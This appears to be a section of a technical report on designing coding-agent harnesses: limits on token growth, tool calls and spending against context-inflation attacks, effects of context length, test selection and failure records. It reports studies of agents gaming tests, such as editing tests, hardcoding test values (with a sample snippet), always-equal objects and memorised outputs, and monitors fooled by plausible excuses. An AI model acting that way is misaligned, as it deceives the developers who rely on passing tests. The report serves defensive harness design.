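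| Prompt tokens in the session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth since the previous call, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with a tool call | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in the session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

There is also a limit of two, three or five tool calls in any one turn.

The growth rule uses Δp<sub>t</sub>, the difference between the prompt at call t and the one before it. It stops the session if

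Δp<sub>t</sub> > τ or (Δp<sub>t</sub> / p<sub>1</sub> > θ and Δp<sub>t</sub> > 2,000)

where τ is the limit in tokens and θ is the limit as a multiple of the first prompt. Suppose the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and the thresholds are moderate. An increase of 3,500 tokens stops the session because it is more than three times the first prompt. The 2,000-token floor prevents very small increases from doing so when the first prompt is tiny.

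Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against each set of thresholds, and every set stopped all of them. With the growth limit in place, most attacks ended at the second turn. Without it, most types lasted until the fourth, fifth or sixth turn and cost several times as much before the other limits stopped them. The researchers also built sequences that stayed below the growth limit. The other limits stopped these, and none cost more than $0.105. Because the sequences were fixed in advance, this doesn't test an attacker who adjusts to the limits during a session.

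The moderate growth rule wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 legitimate runs of at most eight turns, both with unusually small first prompts. The moderate cap of five consecutive tool turns was a more serious problem for longer work. It interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, each at its sixth turn.

Zhang and colleagues solved this by enforcing the turn cap only when the history was also growing too fast. The revised cap interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the researchers had used the same workflows to design the revision, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. The $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven of the workflows.

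A spending limit that is slightly too low can waste money. In another test, agents worked on 24 tasks with ten checkpoints each. With a fixed limit of $0.10 per task, they completed 13 tasks, and the limit interrupted nine others after the ninth checkpoint. A second policy allowed up to $0.16 if the harness had verified enough progress, and agents completed 22. The average session cost more, but the cost per completed task fell from about $0.18 to $0.12. The higher limit alone might explain the improvement, because the test did not include a fixed $0.16 limit.

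For test repair, the number of failing tests that now pass is a natural measure of progress. The harness would have to run those tests itself and check that the agent hadn't weakened them before releasing more money.

Few tool servers have limits of this kind. Zhang and colleagues audited the code of 95 public projects for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost. Server developers may not be responsible for setting these limits. The maintainers of the protocol's Python toolkit closed the researchers' report, saying that the host application has to control how tool results return to the context.

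### The limits applied to the payment repair

The table below shows the call at which an honest payment repair would first exceed each limit. It uses Fable 5.2's ordinary input price and, as before, leaves out file reads and the model's replies.

| Limit | Full logs, moderate | Full logs, relaxed | Records, moderate | Records, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens in one call | 2 | 8 | never | never |
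| Prompt tokens in the session | 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Growth | 2 | 2 | never | never |
| Consecutive tool turns | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Tool calls in the session | 16 | never | 16 | never |
| Spending | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

With full logs, every limit except the relaxed cap on total tool calls would stop the repair before it finished. The first log adds 60,000 tokens, which exceeds even the relaxed growth limit. The growth rule measures only size, so it can't distinguish a legitimate log from a hostile tool's padding. Failure records add 1,500 tokens at a time, below the rule's 2,000-token floor, so they never trigger it.

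The other limits would still stop the repair with records. The strict thresholds would block even the first call, because its prompt has 10,000 tokens and the limit is 8,000. These values suited short experiments on cheaper models. On Fable 5.2, $0.10 buys only 12,500 tokens of uncached input, so a team would have to choose its own thresholds.

For a repair with records and a working cache, a team might allow 10,000 tokens of growth per call, 40 tool turns and $3. The growth limit leaves room for ordinary source files and replies but would catch a full log that entered the history by mistake. Shorter test output makes this limit practical, because a team that keeps sending full logs has to set it above 60,000 tokens, and a hostile tool could then add almost that much at every call.

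Growth limits can also miss attacks. If an agent spread the 57,255 output tokens reported in *Beyond Max Tokens* evenly over six calls, each call would add about 9,500 tokens to the history, just under the 10,000-token limit. Catching that attack would require a cap on spending or total prompt size.

An attacker who only wants to prevent repairs could also trigger the growth rule with one large result. The harness could withhold that result and request a shorter version so that the rest of the session can continue.

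### Budgets based on honest runs

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, offer a way to set limits from data. In this November 2026 system, trusted software divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each a token budget once. Retrying a subtask or changing the plan doesn't renew its budget. The budget is

B = ⌈(1 + ε) · max(Ŷ, q<sub>1</sub>)⌉

where Ŷ is an upper estimate of the tokens a subtask needs, based on honest runs, and q<sub>1</sub> is the most its first model call could use. The margin ε was 2% in the experiments.

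Before each call, a gateway reserves enough tokens for the whole prompt and the longest permitted reply. If the budget is too small for the reservation, the gateway blocks the call. Otherwise, it returns any unused tokens afterwards. The spending limit in *Persistent Billable State*, by contrast, takes effect only after a call has exceeded it. Reservations depend on a reliable maximum for the reply, and Khan warns that some reasoning models generate hidden tokens that the provider bills for but the ordinary output cap doesn't limit.

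Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly in customer service, against an agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets. With Qwen3.8-Flash as the model and each attack at its highest intensity, the system used 76.9% fewer tokens when a tool returned one huge result, 22.5% fewer when unwanted text built up in the history, and 5.1% fewer when false errors provoked retries. These percentages count input and output tokens together, so they aren't comparable with the ratios above. Without an attack, the system used about as many tokens as the agent without budgets and completed the same share of tasks.

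The savings sometimes meant that agents completed fewer tasks. At the highest intensity of the attack that built up text in the history, agents completed 43% of tasks with budgets and 57% without them. Completion rates would have been far lower if every exhausted budget had ended the task. The system reserves 10% of its total allowance for recovery and permits up to three attempts, each starting from verified progress with a clean context. Across all intensities of the huge-result attack, agents completed 64% of tasks with recovery and 23% without it.

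Test repair is harder to divide in advance, because nobody knows which files or modules are involved until the agent has investigated. A team could still set one budget for the whole repair, based on its own normal runs. But if the team bases that budget on runs with full logs and keeps it after switching to failure records, an attacker or a runaway loop could use almost 2.3 million spare tokens per repair, at a cost of about $18 at Fable 5.2's uncached price.

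## What extra context does to the quality of the fix

Failure records cost less than full logs and expose less information, but few teams would accept them if the agent then fixed fewer bugs. The extra text in a full log could contain a clue that helps the repair, or it could mislead the model. Giving the agent access to tests creates another problem, because it can write code that passes them without doing what the developer wanted.

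### Distraction and length

Extra context can lower the quality of a fix in two ways. A model uses a mechanism called attention to give each earlier token in the prompt a weight, and passages that resemble the needed fact compete with it for that weight. Length may also lower quality by itself, even when the model has found the right fact and nothing nearby looks similar.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) examined distraction in 18 models. In one experiment, the model had to find the best writing advice that the narrator got from a college classmate. One sentence in a long text gave the answer, and up to four distractors gave similar but wrong ones, such as the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops in longer texts. Adding unrelated text also lowered accuracy. When unsure, Claude models tended to reply that the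 text contained no answer, while GPT models were the most likely to answer wrongly with confidence.

A test log is full of distractors in this sense. The payment suite's 4,000 tests probably include dozens that mention refunds and rounding, and some of those print warnings even though they pass. The database's start-up messages are merely irrelevant. Chroma's results suggest that the refund warnings would do more harm than the start-up messages, although Chroma didn't test logs.

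Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts of a problem at the start of a prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. In one version the filler was whitespace. In another, run on two small open models, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, and only the distance between the facts and the question changed. The table gives the share of problems solved in HumanEval, an older benchmark of short programming problems.

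| Model | Filler | None | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whitespace | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | Whitespace | 90.2% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Whitespace | 86.0% | 75.0% | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Masked | 57.3% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 7.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Masked | 34.8% | 26.3% | 24.4% | 26.9% |

Llama's collapse is striking because the model could attend to exactly the same text as before. The large commercial models lost far less. GPT-4o solved five fewer of the 164 problems at 30,000 tokens. Gemini did worst with the shortest filler, which is hard to explain by length.

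Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model recites the relevant facts and then solves the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. A failure record works in much the same way for a failing test, except that the harness, rather than the model, picks out the facts.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

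All of those models are now old. No one seems to have published a rerun of either experiment on models from late 2026, but newer benchmarks cover similar ground.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models and found that the leading commercial ones, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had roughly reached the ceiling on finding a fact in a long text, even at 512,000 tokens. The same models did much worse at state tracking, which means working out the current state of something after a long series of changes. In one task, the model saw some files and a series of commits, then had to give a few lines of the final code. Across the benchmark's tasks, some models' scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

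That figure overstates the danger for test repair. In the state-tracking tasks, a longer prompt also contains more changes to follow, so the task itself gets harder. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to solve these tasks by writing code, but a repair agent can reopen the file. The payment agent still faces a small version of the problem. By call 20, its history contains three logs from three different states of the code, and a failure in the first log may no longer exist. Short records have the same weakness, but they contain less text that could confuse the agent.

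The effects of task difficulty and context length seem to compound each other. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did quite well on synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens, but every model's performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

The best evidence on coding agents comes from *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, November 2026). They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol with a simple harness that either kept the full history or compacted it whenever it passed a set length. They also tried an extreme version in which the model updated a written summary of its progress after every action, then started again with an empty history. The table shows the share of tasks completed on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line jobs.

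| Model and benchmark | Full history | Best compaction setting | One action per context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

The middle column makes compaction look better than it is because it shows only the best of four settings. Across all settings and six benchmarks, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.7 percentage points to a gain of 5.6. For each model, accuracy fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of 22 settings.

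Some of the apparent gains are probably chance. GPT 5.6 Sol did best on SWE-bench when compaction began at 36,000 tokens, but its typical session with the full history peaked at 18,000, so more than half the tasks would have had little or nothing to compact. The experiment is also limited evidence about a harness that adds a 60,000-token log at the second call, because few sessions were nearly that long. For histories of ordinary length, though, neither keeping the surplus context nor removing it seems to hurt a current agent much.

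Belcak and colleagues found much larger differences with long documents. Compared with putting the whole text in the prompt, storing the documents as files and letting the agent read selected parts changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40 points for Opus 4.5 and by +1 to +30.9 points for GPT 5.6 Sol. Shorter context may not explain all of the difference, because the agents that read selectively also had command-line tools for searching and counting, and some documents were too long for Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window.

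### Long contexts and long tasks

When studies compare short and long coding tasks, it is often unclear whether a failure was caused by the amount of text or by the task itself. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which argues for limiting a coding agent's context, cites a strong model whose score on a software-engineering benchmark fell from 29% to 3% as the window grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. It also repeats practitioners' rule of thumb to be cautious once a window is about 40% full, but warns that this threshold is unproven.

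*WitnessGym* (2026) asked agents to write tests that expose a bug, with or without a record of the program's execution. With the record, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases with short execution contexts and 52% of those with long ones. The success rate of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 36 percentage points between the short and long cases. However, even without the record, every agent did worse on the long cases than on the short ones, so the extra text can't be the whole explanation. The long cases were probably harder to begin with.

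*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested models on tasks that require up to eight repairs that depend on one another. From the shallowest to the deepest tasks, the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens, and the average score of nine models fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Most of the prompt growth occurred by a depth of four, but scores kept falling after that. Scores also fell with depth among runs with prompts of similar length. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the chain of dependent repairs rather than from longer prompts.

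Shortening the history made models perform worse in one set of experiments. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about half with a shortened one.

Mittal's result seems to contradict that of Belcak and colleagues, but the two studies shortened the history differently. Belcak and colleagues had a strong model write down what it needed before discarding anything. Mittal carried over a state and kept only a window of recent turns, and the models tested included old, small ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Dropping the agent's own notes is riskier than leaving out the output of 3,997 passing tests.

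### Full and reduced CI logs

*LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) tested models on logs from 35 real failures in GitHub's CI service. The models had to diagnose each failure from either the full log or one of ten reduced versions. Diagnoses gained credit for naming the right cause, files and evidence, and lost credit for false claims, with a maximum score of 1.

With a single call and no tools, the models scored 0.353 on the full log and 0.670 on the best reduction. The full logs averaged 275,000 tokens, and the two Claude models tended to give no diagnosis above about 120,000, so much of the gap comes from logs that were too big. The payment log is well below that size, at 60,000 tokens, so the team shouldn't expect reducing it to double the score.

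Oin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools for searching the original log, with a limit of five turns. The full log now scored 0.688 and the best reduction 0.749. Oin warns that with only 35 cases, averages could shift by 0.05, so most of that difference could be noise. Agents that started with the full log made 1.68 tool calls per case, compared with 0.37 for those that started with the best reduction.

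In a smaller test, *LogSieve* (2026) had GPT-4o classify 20 CI failures from full and reduced logs, and the answers matched in 16 cases. The test measured agreement, not accuracy, so the reduced log may have led to the better answer in some of the other four.

Neither study had the model repair the code, and a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct fix. Still, the studies suggest that a well-chosen extract is at least as good a starting point as the full log, provided that the agent can ask for more.

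### Repository instruction files

Teams also add context deliberately, through instructions in project memory files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), these files cover topics such as project structure, coding conventions and test commands. They vary widely, and one project's file has only 21 lines.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested several coding agents with and without AGENTS.md files and found no significant improvement in success. The agents followed the files' instructions well, and as a result tested and explored more thoroughly. This extra work adds calls and tool output, which the customer pays for, apparently without getting more bugs fixed.

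An earlier study of Codex agents reported that context files saved time and tokens. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, points out that the study didn't control for how the file reached the model. Khatri compares three setups on real repositories: the full file in every session, a hint that lets the agent look up relevant pages, and no file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists Khatri's study and Gloaguen and colleagues' study as null or conflicting results, and advises teams to measure their instruction files and maintain them like any other configuration.

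A single line in a context file can be useful even if these averages don't show it. If the payment tests only run after a particular set-up command, a file that gives the command could save the agent several failed attempts. A general description of the payment service's architecture is less likely to help, because the agent can read the code.

### Code written for the tests

In the payment example, an agent that has read the test for the 10.00-euro refund could add this to the refund code:

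```
if amount == Decimal("10.00"):
    return Decimal("10.00")
```

The test now passes, but every customer with a different refund still loses a cent. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this visible-test overfitting, a term that covers any behaviour that depends on a test's sample inputs, file names or expected strings. Real cases are usually less obvious. In one, an agent working on the open-source date library Carbon added a branch to match the configuration in a visible test. The branch might or might not work for other users.

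In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tests contradict the task to measure how often agents cheat. They took coding problems from existing benchmarks and either changed one expected value or added an assertion that conflicted with another. They told the agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Since no honest solution could pass, every pass counted as cheating.

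On 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases with one changed value and 54% with conflicting assertions. On simpler, single-file problems with one changed value, it cheated in only 2.9%. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, including special cases like the one above and objects that compare as equal to anything, such as an error code GPT-5 created that was equal to every string.

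These rates apply when a test is wrong, which happens in real projects. If the payment test expected 10.01 because someone mistyped it, a good agent would report the mistake. The rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat on an ordinary bug, where an honest solution exists and is often easier.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tests that an honest solution could pass. Agents built 30 programs from written specifications, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and held-out tests, which the agent could not read, checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test did both at once. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between the two pass rates:

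Δ = s<sub>val</sub> − s<sub>test</sub>

where s<sub>val</sub> is the share of visible tests passed and s<sub>test</sub> the share of held-out ones. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on how the harness organised repeated attempts. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. The gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

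Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursues the measure of success at the expense of the measure's purpose. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs, but the label is too strong for the whole gap, because an agent that honestly tried to build a database and got the interactions wrong would also have one. For a team deciding whether to merge the code, the cause matters less than the fact that passing the visible tests was a poor predictor of passing the rest.

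The figures are for programs built from scratch. A refund fix changes a few lines in a system that already works, which leaves less room for this kind of failure.

### Hidden and read-only tests

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell to almost zero. This result is nearly true by definition, because an agent that can't read a test would have to guess the altered value in it. It doesn't show that the agents had become more honest. Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

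Making the tests read-only worked better overall. It restored the agents' performance on the original tasks and stopped them from gaining anything by editing the tests. It was most effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated that way, but it did nothing to prevent special cases. Restricting what the agents could do, rather than what they could read, removed a good part of the problem with little harm to the repair.

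Instructions also reduced cheating, but unevenly. On the single-file problems with conflicting tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and report a flawed test cut its cheating rate from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change only reduced it from 66% to 54%. Letting the agents end the task by asking for human intervention was more effective there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Zhong and colleagues found that this option reduced performance on solvable tasks relatively little, so it is easy to add to a repair agent's instructions.

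Checking the result with another model is a weaker safeguard. On the SWE-bench tasks, monitors based on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 42% to 65% of the cheating. They missed some cases because the agent gave a plausible excuse, such as compatibility with older code.

Hidden tests only work if the agent can't find them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts held-out tests or a finished solution where an agent could find them, and marks them so that any access can be detected. It then checks whether agents access them and whether forbidding this changes what they do. In the payment example, an agent with an unrestricted shell could search the disk for held-out refund tests.

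### When more tests and longer logs help

The case for showing an agent the tests is that they define what the code should do, often more precisely than anything else in the project. If a developer types only "fix the failing tests", the failing assertion is the entire specification, and an agent that can't see it has to guess the intended behavior.

One failing assertion may not be enough to identify the correct fix. Suppose a currency conversion produces a refund of 9.996 euros, and the code drops the third decimal place, returning 9.99 instead of the expected 10.00. Rounding to the nearest cent would pass the test, but so would always rounding up. Another test, which already passes, might convert a different refund to 5.001 euros and expect 5.00. That test rules out always rounding up, but it isn't in the failure records because it hasn't failed.

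The agent may not need to read the second test in advance. If it rounds up and the harness then runs the whole suite, the second test fails and produces its own record. The agent uses a few extra calls but can still reach the right answer. This works only if the harness runs more tests than it shows the agent and somebody has written the second test.

Results on SWE-bench offer some evidence that agents can fix faults without seeing the tests that judge the fix. The agents work from a written description of the fault, and GPT 5.6 Sol solved 84.4% of the tasks this way in experiments by Belcak and colleagues. Those descriptions come from real bug reports, and the agents could also read the rest of the repository. A vague instruction would probably give worse results.

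Letting an agent submit several times and see which tests had failed raised its success on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, on average across the models that Zhong and colleagues tested. It also raised cheating on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. For most teams, this feedback is probably still worth giving if the tests are read-only and the agent can ask for help, since contradictory tests are much rarer than ordinary bugs.

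More examples can also help a model infer a pattern. In some of Yen and colleagues' tasks, such as predicting a chess player's next move from past games, strong models improved as the input grew to a moderate length and then got worse. More logs might similarly help a model diagnose a fault that appears only on some runs. Ten logs could show that a refund test fails only when it runs just after midnight, which no single failure record would reveal.

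In Oin's single-call test, the shortest input scored lowest. One tool cut the logs to an average of 810 tokens. With these shortened logs, the model scored 0.249, lower than even with the full log, and was confidently wrong in 13% of cases. With the full log it was never confidently wrong, partly because it often gave no answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could search the original log, the score for the 810-token version rose to 0.689, almost the same as for the full log, but the agent needed 2.6 tool calls per case.

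## Choosing which tests the agent runs and reads

A team that lets an agent run the whole suite and read all its output has made three decisions at once: which tests run, which results the agent sees, and which test code it may read. The team can set a different limit for each. In the payment example, it could run all 4,000 tests, return three failure records, and let the agent open a single test file.

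### Running tests outside the model

The harness can run the tests outside the agent's shell by sending the code to a test host, a machine the agent doesn't control. The host runs the suite and returns one record per failure. Most test frameworks can write their results to a structured file, so the host doesn't need to pick the failures out of the log. Passing tests still take computer time, but they add no tokens to the agent's context.

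Running fewer tests mainly saves time and doesn't replace returning only failure records, which limits what the agent can read. At the suite's average of 15 tokens per test, the raw output of 120 tests would be about 1,800 tokens, nearly as short as the three failure records, but it would still include the database password printed by the set-up code.

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench. They then gave three agents 200 tasks, with and without permission to run code. The two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, solved only 1.25 percentage points more of the tasks on average when they could run tests freely. Without test runs, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens, while Codex's token use changed much less.

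This is weaker evidence against running tests than it looks. Of the commercial agents' fixes that failed the official evaluation, 81% to 100% had passed the agents' own checks. The official evaluation includes tests that developers wrote alongside the real fix, and the agents didn't have those tests. In test repair, the failing tests already exist, so running them should be more informative.

The third agent, which used a small open model with a 65,000-token window, did best when allowed one test run. With unlimited runs, test output crowded the window, and the agent produced a patch for only 50 tasks in one set of 100, down from 74.

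### How regression test selection works

A regression test checks that something that used to work still does. Regression test selection picks the tests that a change could affect. It starts with a map from each test to the code it uses. A tool can build this map from coverage, by recording which code runs during each test, or from a dependency graph, by following imports and references in the source. Datadog sells a tool that records the files each test uses and skips tests that a change doesn't affect.

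The tool then compares the new code with the old and selects every test whose code includes something that changed:

S = { t : D(t) ∩ M ≠ ∅ }

where D(t) is the code that test t depends on and M is the set of changed pieces. The host runs the tests in S and updates the map. Before anyone merges the change, the host runs the full suite to catch anything the map missed.

Suppose a developer changes `round_refund`, a function in `payments/refunds.py`. The map shows that 120 tests in six files use it; three of those tests fail. If all tests take about the same time, these 120 take 22 seconds, compared with 12 minutes for the full suite. Running the selected tests three times and the full suite once before merging takes about 13 minutes, instead of 36 for three full runs. The short runs also finish before the provider's five-minute cache expires.

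The host has to select tests again after each edit the agent makes. If the agent traces the fault to the currency module and changes that instead, a different set of tests could fail.

The number of tests a tool can skip depends heavily on how finely the map divides the code. In Python, importing one file often loads many others. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) found in *Names Are All You Need* that a typical test file imports 83% of a project's source files, directly or indirectly. A tool that tracked whole files and ran every test a change might affect could therefore skip only 7.4% of test files.

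Their own tool, NameRTS, tracks individual functions, classes and shared variables. It starts with the names a test file uses, finds every piece of code with one of those names, adds the names that code uses, and repeats until it finds nothing new. Unrelated functions can share a name, so this selects too much, and NameRTS removes some of the excess using records of earlier runs. On 500 commits from ten projects, it skipped 69.9% of test files and cut total testing time by 45.6%.

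### When a selection is safe

A selection is safe if it includes every test whose result the change could alter. Wang and colleagues checked this by recording which test files used the changed code. NameRTS was safe for 498 of the 500 commits. An earlier tool, BabelRTS, was safe for only 76.6% of them. For commits in the plotting library matplotlib, it was safe for 14%, partly because it looked for the source code in the wrong folder.

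The case for trusting earlier runs is that a test which repeats the same steps can't reach changed code that it didn't reach before. The argument fails when something outside the map changes the steps:

- **Reflection.** A program can look up a function by a name it assembles while running, so reading the source doesn't reveal the link. NameRTS records common lookups of this kind, but doesn't follow code that a program generates and runs as text.
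- **Shared state.** In one of the two unsafe commits, an earlier test had left a result in a cache. A later test therefore skipped a function that NameRTS was watching, and the map lost the link.
- **Outside libraries.** In the other, a library called back into the project's code. NameRTS doesn't analyse libraries, so it missed the connection.
- **Configuration.** If the payment service reads its rounding rule from a settings file, changing that file alters refunds without changing any function. Wang and colleagues excluded commits that changed only non-Python files, so their 99.6% safety rate doesn't cover this case. The simplest precaution is to run the full suite whenever such a file changes.

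Shared state can also make the test suite unreliable. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, describes tests that relied on "fixtures nobody owned". Meiklejohn estimates that agents wasted 1.7 to 2.5 million tokens over 168 CI runs, 49 of which failed.

Flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code, can lead an agent to try to repair code that works. If 40 of the payment tests each fail 1% of the time, at least one will fail in about 33% of full runs. A selection of 120 tests would include about one of the 40, so false alarms would be much rarer. The host can also rerun each failed test a few times before it sends the agent a record.

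### Giving agents the selected tests

Few agents use this kind of analysis. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), most ask a language model which tests look relevant. The model can leave out a test that would have caught a fault, or include an irrelevant one that leads the agent to reject a correct fix.

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents TestPrune, a tool that combines the two approaches. TestPrune has to choose tests before a fix exists, so a model reads the bug report and predicts which functions are at fault and which ten test files are relevant. TestPrune then measures which lines of those functions each test covers, and repeatedly adds the test that covers the most lines not yet covered. This reduced suites of roughly 9,000–12,000 tests to an average of nine, and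 cut the running time from almost 24 minutes to 52 seconds.

The agents could run these tests with a single command and were instructed to do so at the start and after each candidate fix.

| Agent and benchmark | Solved without TestPrune | Solved with TestPrune | Average cost without | Average cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench Lite | 56.7% | 62.0% | $1.18 | $0.91 |
| Trae Agent, SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 70.2% | $0.62 | $0.57 |

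Both gains in tasks solved are statistically significant. It's unclear how much selection itself contributed, because no agent had an equally convenient command for running the full suite. After the change, SWE-agent solved 24 new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, and Trae Agent gained 43 and lost 17. In most of the lost cases, the selected tests missed the bug, and the agent stopped as soon as they all passed.

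*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that writes a text file listing the tests related to each source file. A 20-line instruction tells the agent to fix the bug, search the text file for related tests and run them. With a small local model on 100 tasks, the share of previously passing tests that the agent's changes broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling the agent to write tests first, without giving it the text file, raised the share to 9.94%.

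The improvement is less solid than those figures suggest. Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests, and in one of them the agent with the map submitted no change. The share of submitted changes that broke at least one test rose slightly, from 30.2% to 33.3%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 31% to 29%. In a second trial, with another model and 25 tasks, the number solved rose from six to eight with the map, which could easily be chance.

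Of the two studies, TestPrune is the better evidence that selected tests help an agent. Neither study used a model from late 2026, and stronger models may benefit less because they may already choose tests well.

### The fields of a failure record

After the tests run, the host has to decide what to report. One of the three records in the payment example might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
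|---|---|
| Test | `test_refund_after_conversion` |
| Location | `tests/test_refunds.py`, line 52 |
| Assertion | expected 10.00, got 9.99 |
| Stack frames | the test function only |
| Changed code that the test uses | `round_refund` in `payments/refunds.py` |
| Values at that function | received 9.996, returned 9.99 |
| Repeat runs | failed 3 of 3; passed before the change |

With a few lines of source code from each location, the record is about 500 tokens long.

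The stack trace doesn't help much here because the refund code has already returned by the time the assertion fails. The changed function comes from the selection map, so the host can add it with almost no extra work. This field may mislead the agent, though. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of models repairing regressions, found that information about the change that introduced a bug sometimes led a model to undo the change when that was the wrong fix.

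Test names can mislead too. In the same study, the name `leftInputUnclosed` led the model to a line that closed an input, and the model missed the real cause. The values are better evidence than the name, but the name still belongs in the record because the agent needs it to rerun the test.

*DebugRepair* (2026) shows why with a bug in a charting library. The program limited a negative number to zero, then calculated a colour from the original number and crashed. A model that sees only the error message would tend to limit the colour value just before the crash, which hides the fault. Printing the intermediate values shows that the program used the wrong variable. In the payment example, an input of 9.996 and an output of 9.99 point to rounding and rule out a deducted fee.

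Some values are too large to include. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) describes a small model that could not fix a bug using a failing test with a 3 MB input. After an automatic reducer cut the input to three lines that still triggered the bug, the same model fixed it. Other values may contain personal data or planted instructions, so the host should report only the variables and types the team has approved.

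The host can also remove repeated code. If several failing tests inherit the same code, *Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework* (2025) includes that code only once. *Knowledge-Enhanced Program Repair for Data Science Code* (2025) removes warnings and local file paths from error messages, partly for privacy, but a repair agent still needs paths within the project.

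Even a good record can lack information the agent needs. About a fifth of the failures classified in the regression study needed information that was in neither the faulty function nor the error message, so the agent needs a way to ask for more.

### The one test file the agent may open

All three failing tests are in `tests/test_refunds.py`, so the team lets the agent read that file but not change it. The file shows how the tests create a customer and a payment, details that a failure record leaves out. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had patched the wrong function in Django, a web framework. With the selected tests, it found the right function from a test's name and copied the test's structure to reproduce the bug.

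The agent still cannot read the other five files, so it has fewer test values to write special cases for. The host still runs the affected tests in those files, including the 5.001-euro test, which fails if the agent's code always rounds up. If it fails, the agent would receive a fourth record, and the team could let the agent read that file as well.

### Keeping held-out tests separate

The 5.001-euro test isn't fully hidden, because its failure record includes the expected value. A held-out test needs stricter handling. The team stores it in a repository that the agent's login can't open and makes sure no copy remains in the project's version history. When the agent submits a change, the host copies the committed code into a fresh container, adds the held-out tests and runs them. It reports whether they passed and discards the rest of the output.

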